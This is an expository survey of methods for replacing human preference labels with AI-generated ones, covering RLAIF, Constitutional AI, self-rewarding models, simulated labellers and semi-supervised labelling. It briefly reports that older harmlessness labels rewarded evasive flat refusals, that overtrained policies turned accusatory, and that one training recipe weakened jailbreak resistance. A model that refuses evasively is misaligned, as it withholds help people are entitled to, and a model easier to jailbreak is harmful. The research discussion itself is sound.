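
A scripted teacher works only when the experimenter already has a reward function, and nobody has one for the quality of a summary or of advice. An AI judge can label such answers without one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study by Google researchers, gives a step-by-step procedure for this and compares the resulting models with models trained on human labels.

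### How a judge produces one label

Suppose the judge has to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. Its prompt starts with instructions. The basic version asks which summary is better, while a detailed version first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like a guide for human labellers. The developer can then add a few worked examples. The post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, follow, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", which the judge completes.

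The Google researchers read the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as its next token and rescale them to add up to 1, so raw probabilities of 0.56 and 0.24 become 0.7 and 0.3. This keeps information that a written choice would lose, since the model would write "1" whether it gave that answer a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

The researchers can also have the judge reason first. They end the prompt by asking the model to explain which summary is better. They then add its explanation to the prompt, followed by the usual ending, and read the two probabilities as before.

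They then repeat the whole procedure with the summaries in the opposite order. If summary A gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is the average, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The reward model trains on this soft label with the loss

loss = −0.6 × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.4 × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is lowest when A's score is 0.41 above B's. A hard label, which records only that A won, gives no such minimum, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. The same happens with unanimous labels in DPO. Soft labels avoid this problem, provided that the judge's probabilities reflect how likely each response is to be preferred.

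Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF. Google's objective multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the KL divergence by β, with β = 0.05. This is equivalent to leaving the reward unscaled and giving the KL divergence a weight of about 0.053.

### Scoring answers without a reward model

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from the model's training data. The Google researchers call this staleness, and they tested a variant, direct RLAIF, that avoids it by leaving out the reward model. During training, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the score is

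score = sum over i from 1 to 10 of i × P(i)

where P(i) is the probability the judge gives to the rating i. If it gives 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1. The researchers rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

The judge now has to run on every answer the policy produces, so the experiments used XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family. Human raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. In 60% of comparisons, they also preferred them to summaries from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat the starting one in 66% of comparisons.

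### Labels from written principles

Researchers at Anthropic had already used AI labels for part of a model's training in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the judge must choose the less harmful response, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The judge receives the conversation, the principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), and the probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label.

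This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train one preference model, their name for a reward model. They then used it to train the policy, starting from a model that had learned from revisions of its own harmful answers.

Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. When the judge reasoned first, its explanation usually included its choice, so the probabilities read afterward were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

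The clamp is a tuning parameter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, moving a label from 99% to 60% shrinks the corresponding reward gap from 4.6 to 0.41. With the KL weight unchanged, smaller gaps keep the policy closer to its starting point. The same preference model was also trained on human helpfulness labels, so shrinking the harmlessness gaps probably also reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, much as a lower reward mix weight would.

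Crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels. But the test was not quite fair to the human labels, because the workers' instructions had changed. The earlier workers had chosen the more harmless response, and a flat refusal is harmless. The workers who scored the finished models were told to prefer a response that engaged with the request and explained its objection. Bai and colleagues suspect that the older labels rewarded evasiveness, so part of the advantage may have come from better instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

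### A direct trial of human and AI labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* made a more even comparison. Its policies and reward models were all built on PaLM 2 XS, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 L. One reward model learned from the human labels in a preference dataset, and the other from the judge's labels. Human raters then ranked the trained policies' answers, with three raters for each of about 2,000 sets. The table gives the share of comparisons won and an estimate of that share had both answers been equally long.

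| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels is statistically significant in the uncorrected figures. On harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately and rated 88% of responses harmless with AI labels, compared with 76% with human labels and 64% for the starting model.

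The equal results are surprising because the reward models were not equally accurate. On summaries, the model trained on human labels matched 79.3% of human choices outside its training data, and the model trained on AI labels matched 74.2%. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. The test favours the human-trained model, since its training labels came from the same source as the test labels, but a developer who looked only at these accuracies would still have expected human labels to produce the better policy. Combining the two sets of labels did not help. On summaries, the policy trained with both sets beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment.

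Larger judges agreed with people more often. PaLM 2 L matched 78.0% of human choices between summaries, the middle-sized S model 73.8% and XS 62.7%. The researchers compared the top figure with an estimate that human labellers agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such pairs. That comparison favours the judge, because they had kept only pairs on which the human labeller had expressed high confidence, and those are presumably easier.

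Even with XS, a weak judge, the trained policy beat the starting model 68% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 71% achieved with the large judge. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used an even smaller judge, the 125-million-parameter OPT-125M, to label preferences for training policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. These policies did about as well as policies trained on human feedback, and sometimes better. A small judge specialised for the task could also be more effective than GPT-4 working from a prompt alone.

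Today's models are far more capable than these older judges, so their labels should be better if the trend with size has continued. But agreement with people cannot rise much on close pairs, where people disagree among themselves. Outsiders would find it difficult to repeat Google's trial with the labels behind a current model. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

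### When the judge is stronger than the teacher

A model trained with AI labels may improve because preference training works well, or just because a stronger model took part in its training. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models at the time first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model.

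Sharma and colleagues repeated this recipe with several base models, using 10% of the requests for imitation and the rest for DPO. DPO raised win rates on AlpacaEval by more than ten points in most cases. They then trained the same base models only to imitate GPT-4's answers, using all the requests. For every base model, this matched or beat imitation followed by DPO. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, DPO added little or nothing. The result was the same when Claude supplied both.

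The explanation uses a toy problem with 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Training on labels that compare only the student's own answers can move the student towards the best of them, but it has hardly any excellent answers to reinforce. Imitating the teacher therefore earns a higher average reward. The calculation set the weight β to 0.1, and a smaller value would risk overoptimisation.

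The toy problem does not match the real runs exactly, because each pair in those runs contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, so good answers were available. Another experiment suggests that the base model itself limited performance. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on pairs built from its own answers and 47.6% after training on pairs built from Mistral 7B's. Mistral won 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by 2.6 points, while the two models stayed more than 20 points apart.

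This critique compares AI labels with AI-written answers, and it does not show that human labels are better than either. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim in the same way. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so preference training can still help when the data come from people. A language model, however, can write a good answer itself, and this may cost less than having it read and compare two.

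A stronger judge doesn't explain all of Google's results, because the helpful-dialogue policy in direct RLAIF improved with labels from its own starting model. Imitation is also limited because it aims at the teacher's level. In the toy problem, preference training could have taken the student past the teacher if some of the student's answers had ranked above the 80th percentile. A developer with access to a stronger model has good reason to try imitating it first, but this isn't an option for someone who already has the strongest model.

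### Models that judge their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model label its own answers in repeated rounds. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A fine-tuned version of the model had written the judging examples, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

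Each round then went as follows:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, adding a point for each of five criteria such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the researchers take the average.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
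5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, at a coefficient of 0.1, and the next round begins with the result.

The first round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compared the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% before the first round to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. These win rates lack the length correction used in later AlpacaEval results. In direct comparisons with the starting model, the model after one round won 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, with the rest tied.

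Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became a better judge as it trained, which a fixed reward model cannot do. But the training relied on two outside models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the requests, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop. Scores for mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and the researchers conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

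*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of AI judges, notes more generally that accurate rewards are harder to ensure when one model both writes the answers and scores them.

A simplified version of the loop, analysed in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), shows how this could go wrong. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Each round trains the model to change the log-odds between two answers by an amount equal to their current log-odds, which squares the odds if the round succeeds exactly. A model that gives one answer 60% and the other 40% would move to 69%, then 84%, then 96% for the first answer. This is an improvement if the first answer is better, but if it is a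 common misconception, the model would be nearly certain of it after three rounds. Asking the model to score answers against written criteria, as Yuan and colleagues did, can bring in knowledge that the probabilities alone do not reflect, but it adds no new facts from outside the model.

### Simulated labellers that need to disagree

Researchers can also use AI labels in place of human ones to find out which training method would work best with people. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for this purpose in *AlpacaFarm*. GPT-4 with a single prompt, which they tried first, agreed with human labellers 65% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66%).

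The simulation needed no more work by that measure, but it gave misleading results in training, especially about overoptimisation. Dubois and colleagues traced the problem to a lack of variability. Labels from a single prompt are much more consistent than labels from a group of people, who disagree with each other and contradict themselves. So they created 13 simulated labellers, with different models, prompts and examples, and reversed 25% of the labels at random. With these changes, the simulator reproduced the overoptimisation seen with human labels.

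If a judge is perfectly consistent and agrees with people 65% of the time, reversing a quarter of its labels lowers that agreement to 57.5%. Two labels for the same pair would then match 62.5% of the time instead of 100%, which is much closer to human behaviour. The real pool mixes 13 labellers, so its figures will differ. Consistency probably matters partly because a reward model can copy a consistent judge closely, which leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit. A developer who used such a judge to choose a KL weight might then choose one too low for human labels.

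Dubois and colleagues tested the full simulator by training with eleven methods on simulated labels and on 10,000 pairs with human labels. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the existing models that the researchers had not trained themselves. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the human price. This is good evidence that simulated labels can rank training methods, but weaker evidence that they can rank settings within one method, where the differences are often smaller.

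### Order, length and favouritism

A preference for one position is the easiest to measure of the biases that can affect all of a judge's labels. The Google researchers showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position twice, which meant choosing a different summary each time.

| Judge | Same position both times | Position it favoured in those cases |
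|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | Second (99%) |

A developer can't remove position bias with a fixed correction, because even models from the same family can favor opposite positions. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders works whichever position it favors. Suppose a judge gives summary A a probability of 0.10 when it comes first and 0.95 when it comes second. If the judge saw only one order, the label would be strongly for or against A depending on which order happened to be used. The average is 0.525, which shows that the judge has hardly any preference. Averaging requires twice as many calls to the judge and leaves many pairs with little information, but it may explain how XS could be a useful judge despite its bias. When Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare finished models, they also tried both orders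 and counted a disagreement as a tie.

Length is harder to deal with, since a longer answer may actually be better. In Google's trial, the starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 for the policy trained on human labels and 164 for the one trained on AI labels. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate for outputs of equal length. The correction removed more than half of each policy's lead on summaries, but only two or three percentage points on helpful dialogue. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, neither source of labels gave a meaningful improvement after this correction.

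The raters here were people, and training on human labels had made summaries longer by almost as much as training on AI labels. Human and AI judges therefore both prefer length, and going back to human labels would not remove that preference. The correction for length depends on the regression being right, and it adjusts the evaluation without changing the policy. The researchers suggest adding a term to the training loss that keeps answers to a similar length, though they did not test one. Lambert considers excess length and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce in training than sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them.

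A judge may also favour answers from its own model or a related one, which complicates Sharma and colleagues' result. They used one model as teacher, judge and final evaluator, so GPT-4 scored models that had learned to write like GPT-4, and Claude scored models that had learned to write like Claude. If either favours its own style, imitation would look better than it is. The design also helps preference training, because training on GPT-4's labels optimises directly for answers that GPT-4 will score highly in the test. Without human raters or a judge from another model family, we can't tell which effect was larger.

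The obvious way to check for favouritism is to use a second judge. The two judges in Mahadik and colleagues' DPO sweep mostly agreed, which supports using one judge to compare settings, but every setting used the same training data. Measuring favouritism directly would require having people and the judge score the same answers, some from the judge's own model and some from other models, and comparing the gap between their scores across the two groups.

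### How much the wording matters

The judge's written instructions are a tuning parameter. The Google researchers varied them while keeping the same judge (PaLM 2 L) and the same pairs. The table shows the share of human choices that the judge matched.

| Instructions | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, with reasoning | 77.5% | **69.1%** | 70.6% |
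| Basic, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | **72.1%** |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | **78.0%** | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |

Most of these differences are small. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 or 0.8 points, although the comparisons are somewhat more precise because they use the same pairs throughout. The best prompt differs from task to task, but the basic prompt with reasoning averages 72.4% across all tasks, compared with 73.1% when each task uses its best prompt. By the logic of Adkins and colleagues' measure, retuning the prompt for each task gains only 0.7 percentage points.

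Some changes lowered agreement more. Adding eight examples to the detailed instructions for summaries reduced it from 77.4% to 69.8%, even though the researchers had picked the examples by hand. When they sampled sixteen explanations and averaged the verdicts, agreement fell from 78.0% to as low as 72.8% as they made the sampling more random. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging over five explanations on their set of 438 comparisons, so the technique's effect may depend on the judge or the task.

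Small differences in agreement can also accompany larger differences between the trained policies. The Google researchers trained one summarising policy with labels from the basic prompt and another with labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. The second set of labels agreed with people 1.9 percentage points more often. Human raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after the correction for length. This compares only two policies, so it is suggestive at best. The first policy's reward model matched human choices more often (77.9% against 74.2%), so choosing a policy by reward model accuracy would have favoured the one that raters liked less.

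Agreement with past human choices also does not reflect changes in what the developer wants. When Bai and colleagues trained their policies for too long, some became harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for. They rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from accusatory and over-reactive responses. The policies' behaviour seemed to improve, but they judged this by reading the responses, so the size of the effect is unknown. With human labels, the same correction would have required new instructions and another round of labelling. Bai and colleagues also found that using all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using a single one.

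## Producing labels without a judge, or with fewer human ones

An AI judge still has to read both answers in every pair. A developer can skip that step by generating the two answers so that one is likely to be better, then recording that one as preferred.

### Learning from two weaker models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this. Two models of different sizes from the same family answered each request, and the larger model's answer always counted as preferred. The researchers aimed to improve a third model, the student, that was already about as good as the larger model or better.

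In a first test with Llama 3.1 8B as the student, the researchers removed answers written by stronger models from UltraFeedback. Fine-tuning the student to imitate the preferred answers that remained lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected. DPO on the pairs containing those answers raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a proof about a simple classifier that answers yes or no. We can picture the classifier as an arrow. It says yes to any input on the same side as the arrow, and its accuracy is 1 minus the angle between its arrow and the correct one, divided by 180°. Each training example moves the student by

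(y_c − y_r) × x

where x is the input and y_c and y_r are the answers, 1 or 0, of the stronger and weaker teacher. Examples on which the teachers agree have no effect. Over many examples, the student moves in the direction of the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's. Here is an invented case in three dimensions.

| | Arrow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | (1, 0, 0) | 100% |
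| Student | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 79.5% |
| Stronger teacher | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 70.5% |
| Weaker teacher | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 59.0% |
| Student plus the teachers' difference | (1.12, 0.6, −0.16) | **83.9%** |

Both teachers are worse than the student, but subtracting one from the other cancels most of their shared error. The difference points mainly along the first coordinate, the only one that matters for the correct answer.

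The teachers' other coordinates can make the student worse. Suppose the teachers have the same accuracies but different errors, with arrows of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.28, −0.96, 0). The stronger teacher now makes the student's mistake and the weaker one makes the opposite mistake. Adding their difference lowers the student's accuracy to 64.1%. The proof shows that this is rare when the teachers' errors point in random directions and there are many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But language models learn from much the same text, so their errors are unlikely to point in random directions.

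Even a helpful difference between two answers indicates only which way the model should change, not how far. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two. When asked to include bold headings, the model used 5.9 per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards, making nearly every word a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the number to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1.

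### How well the method worked, and after how much tuning

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with instruction tuning but no preference training. The comparison dataset was the Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote answers and GPT-4o scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. The averages cover eleven benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average after DPO |
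|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | **63.4** |
| Tülu 3 dataset | several larger models | 63.0 |

These averages make the teachers look weaker than they were. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B beat the student on four of the eleven benchmarks, including mathematics and chat. The student gained 8.4 points on average on those four, but only 1.3 on the seven where Llama was behind, and it got worse on two of those seven. Much of the improvement therefore came where the student could learn by imitating a better model. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the student finished ahead of Llama on three of the four benchmarks where it had started behind.

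Geng and colleagues ran a separate search for each dataset, over four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, DPO coefficients of 5 and 10, and four dataset sizes from 100,000 to about 265,000 pairs. Their version of DPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, so for answers of about 700 tokens these coefficients correspond to roughly 0.007 and 0.014 in the ordinary loss. They then ran the best configuration with five random seeds and reported the best run. Tülu 3's developers had also picked the best of several seeds. After this much selection, a lead of 0.4 points means little, and Geng and colleagues claim only to have matched the Tülu 3 data.

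A judge would have added little here. When GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset, its labels matched the rule "larger model wins" on 80.5% of pairs, and training on those labels gave an average of 62.9.

The gap between the two models matters more. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of seven Qwen sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap in ratings reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the student worse than before training. During those runs, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell. The researchers suspect that when even the rejected answers are much better than the student's own, training pushes the student away from good behaviour.

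The rule can also be right on average but wrong about one quality. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 for resistance against 71.1. Training on pairs of the two models' responses lowered the student's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the requests that the two datasets share probably account for part of the drop.

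These results seem to conflict with those of Sharma and colleagues, who found that imitating a strong teacher worked at least as well as imitation followed by preference training. Here, DPO with answers from the 3B model helped more than imitating the 72B model. But Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained on answers by people and by GPT-4o, so it may have had little to gain from more imitation.

### Opposite prompts and added noise

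In *RLCD* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, a single model answers each request twice, once with a prompt that encourages the desired quality and once with a prompt that discourages it. The first answer counts as preferred. A reward model learns from these pairs, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF. The researchers report better results on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines than with labels from an AI judge, using models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to produce the pairs.

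The method requires prompts that change the intended quality and little else. Suppose the encouraging prompt produces a harmless answer 90% of the time, and the discouraging one still does so 60% of the time because the model does not always follow it. The label is right in 36% of pairs and wrong in 6%. In the other 58%, both answers are harmless or both are harmful, but the method still labels one as better. If the discouraging prompt also makes the model curt, the reward model can learn from these pairs to penalize curtness. Better safety training makes this problem worse because the model follows the discouraging prompt less often.

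*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which starts from a few demonstrations and no preference labels. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then runs it with some of its actions replaced by random ones. It ranks attempts with a smaller share of random actions above those with a larger share, and trains a reward model on these rankings. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, the resulting policies could do considerably better than the demonstrations. As in delta learning, the rankings indicate how to improve beyond the best example in the data.

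D-REX needs performance to fall steadily as noise increases. In a task that takes 20 correct moves in a row, where a random move always fails, a robot succeeds 36% of the time if 5% of its actions are random, 0.3% of the time at 25%, and almost never at 50%. Attempts at 50% and 75% noise nearly all fail, so a label that ranks the first above the second gives little information about the task. Noise can also improve performance. If the copied policy drives into a corner and stays there, a few random moves may free it, and D-REX will then teach the robot that staying in the corner is better.

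### Turning guesses into labels

A reward model trained on a few hundred labels can predict the labels of many other pairs. Researchers call these predictions pseudo-labels, and the difficulty is deciding which to trust.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, use a confidence threshold. Their reward model estimates the probability that one clip of a robot's movement is better than another. If this probability exceeds a threshold τ, the first clip counts as preferred. Otherwise the pair drops out. The loss for one labelled and one unlabelled pair is

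loss = L(labelled pair) + λ × L(unlabelled pair with guessed label) × [confidence > τ]

where L is the usual reward-model loss and the square bracket is again 1 or 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a threshold of 0.99 requires a difference in score of at least 4.6, and one of 0.999 requires 6.9. With a difference of 5, the model is 99.3% confident, so the pair passes the first threshold and fails the second.

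Training on these pairs directly barely changes the model. The gradient with respect to the difference in score has size 1 minus the confidence, here 0.007, which is about 75 times smaller than for a labelled pair on which the model was undecided. SURF gets a larger gradient by cropping the clips. The model guesses the label from the full clips, then trains on shorter pieces of them with that label. If the scores of the pieces differ by only 3, the model's confidence is 95% and the gradient is seven times larger. Cropping assumes that the shorter pieces would receive the same label as the full clips, which fails when a single moment decides the label, such as a fall in the last second.

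Park and colleagues added SURF to PEBBLE, with λ = 1 and four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one in each batch. With a few hundred labels on one robot-arm task, the success rate was close to 100%, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE alone. They set the threshold τ to 0.999 for three tasks and 0.99 for the rest, so it needed some adjustment. The scripted teacher's lack of errors also helps, because a reward model that has confidently learned a mistake will repeat it when labelling similar pairs.

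Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, object that a hard guess at the winner discards the predicted rewards it was based on. They add two losses that don't need a guessed winner. The triplet loss compares the predicted rewards along an unlabelled attempt with those along a labelled pair, and falls to zero once the unlabelled attempt resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one by a set margin. The distance loss makes distances inside the reward model match the number of steps the robot takes between two states. The ordinary loss has a weight of 1, the triplet loss 0.5 and the distance loss 3, which puts all three on a similar scale.

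The triplet loss assumes that the teacher would prefer any attempt nobody has asked about, which is odd because most attempts early in training are bad. The two losses together still did well on both tasks tested. On Quadruped, with up to 1,000 labels, the combination matched a robot trained on the true reward, with a return of about 980, while PEBBLE reached about 400. Each loss also beat PEBBLE when used alone, so the distance loss is useful without the triplet loss and its assumption. On a robot-arm task called Sweep Into, Verma and colleagues report almost 100% success, compared with about 75% for SURF. However, they took SURF's figure from its own paper instead of running both methods under the same conditions, and two tasks are too few to support such a claim well.

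For language models, much of the unlabelled data consists of single answers with nothing to compare them to. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, label each one by comparing its score with a threshold. Their method, SSPO, works as follows:

1. It scores every answer by its average log-probability per token under the current policy, multiplied by β, as in SimPO.
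2. From the labelled pairs, it estimates how the scores of preferred and rejected answers are distributed, and finds the threshold δ that would misclassify the fewest.
3. An unpaired answer with a score r above δ counts as preferred, and any other counts as rejected. The loss is −log σ(r − δ) in the first case and −log σ(δ − r) in the second.
4. The total loss is g × (loss on labelled pairs) + (1 − g) × (loss on guesses). The weight g starts at 1 and shrinks exponentially until it equals the labelled share of the data.

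With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers, g ends at 0.03, so guesses make up nearly all of the loss's weight by then.

The quality of the guesses depends on how far apart the two groups of scores are. If both follow bell curves and the averages are one standard deviation apart, the best threshold misclassifies 31% of answers. At two standard deviations, it misclassifies 16%. The theorem behind SSPO guarantees a threshold that separates the labelled answers without error, but for 611 pairs and 95% certainty, the guarantee requires averages about nine standard deviations apart. In practice the scores overlap, heavily at the start, which is why SSPO relies on the guesses only later.

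The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training with small parts of UltraFeedback.

| Model and share of labels | DPO | Best of the other methods compared | SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 1% | 17.0% | 18.2% | **26.7%** |
| Mistral 7B, 10% | 18.0% | 19.1% | **30.0%** |
| Llama 3 8B, 1% | 12.1% | **14.9%** | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, 10% | 13.0% | 16.7% | **20.7%** |

On Mistral, SSPO with 1% of the labels beat every other method with 10%, but on Llama with 1% it did no better than the best alternative. The DPO runs all used a coefficient of 0.1, far above the 0.005 that worked best on Mistral in Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweep, so tuning DPO might have narrowed the gap. DPO also wasn't trained on the unpaired answers. When SSPO labels one of these as preferred, the loss raises its probability, as ordinary fine-tuning would, and this may explain some of the benefit.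 In one example, the trained model's instructions for sewing on a button used the same step-by-step format as an unpaired answer on the same subject.

SSPO adds several parameters, but its results were not very sensitive to the ones tested. One is the assumed share of good answers among the unpaired answers. Values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave Mistral win rates between 25.6% and 30.0%, and 0.5 was best or tied for best on all three models. Holding g at 0.5 throughout lowered Mistral's score by less than a point with 10% of the labels.

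Evidence that SSPO tolerates wrong labels is weaker. In a toy task, the model had to learn to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest. With ten labelled pairs, half of them reversed, SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy and DPO reached 57.1%. But labels that are wrong half the time can't show which word should win, so the result is probably due more to luck, or to how the researchers chose among runs, than to tolerance of wrong labels. With 100 such pairs, SSPO's accuracy fell to 56.3%. The saving in human work is also indirect, because GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels.

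### Sending some pairs to people

A developer can let an AI judge label most pairs and ask people about the rest, instead of guessing labels from a few human ones. PrefVLM does this for robots. How much this helps depends on which pairs people label.

Suppose an AI judge is right on 95% of easy pairs, which make up 80% of the data, and on 55% of hard ones, so it is right on 87% overall. People can label a fifth of the pairs, and they are right on 97% of easy pairs and 85% of hard ones. If they label a random fifth, the accuracy of the dataset rises to 88.5%. If they label the hard pairs instead, it rises to 93%. But if people are right on only 60% of hard pairs, having them label those pairs gives 88%, compared with 87.5% for a random fifth. People often disagree on close pairs too, so a judge's uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask a person for a label.

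Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, try to predict where human labels will help. They collected both human and AI labels for 10,000 pairs, trained reward models on different mixtures, and fitted another model to predict a reward model's performance from its training mixture. Their router then searches for the mixture with the highest predicted score. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, those trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7 to 13% higher than those trained on human labels alone or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Building the router requires paying for both kinds of label on a sizeable set of pairs, although the researchers report that it also works on other datasets.

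*RLTHF* (2025) needs no such set. It trains a reward model on AI labels and uses the spread of its scores to find pairs the judge probably mislabeled. People correct those labels, the reward model trains again, and the process repeats. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries, the method matched training on fully human labels with 6 to 7% of the human work. It can miss errors that the judge makes consistently, because the reward model learns them too and the scores look normal.

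### Correcting AI labels on average

Statistical correction can deal with consistent errors of this kind. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives the general method, which needs people to label a random sample of the pairs that the AI has labelled. To estimate how often people would prefer model A to model B, the developer calculates

estimate = H + k × (AI_all − AI_sample)

H is A's win rate in the sample according to people, AI_sample is its win rate on the same pairs according to the judge, and AI_all is its win rate on all pairs according to the judge. Suppose the judge prefers A in 60% of 10,000 pairs and in 59% of the 500 that people also labelled. People preferred A in 52% of those 500. With k = 1, the estimate is 52 + (60 − 59) = 53%. The subtraction cancels the judge's seven-point bias, so its labels only adjust for the sample being slightly less favourable to A than the full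 set.

The weight k is a tuning parameter, but the developer can calculate its best value from the sample. If AI labels are plentiful and wins and losses are about equally common, the best k is 2 × agreement − 1, where agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and the person give the same label. The number of human labels needed is then multiplied by 1 − k².

| Agreement between judge and people | Best k | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
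|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 910 |
| 78% | 0.56 | 690 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 360 |

The first two rows match the agreement that Dubois and colleagues found for GPT-4 and the Google researchers found for PaLM 2 L. These savings are modest compared with those reported for routing. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) reports a consistent result. In its experiments with GPT-4, the correction increased the effective number of human samples by up to 50%, so as few as about 670 labels could replace 1,000.

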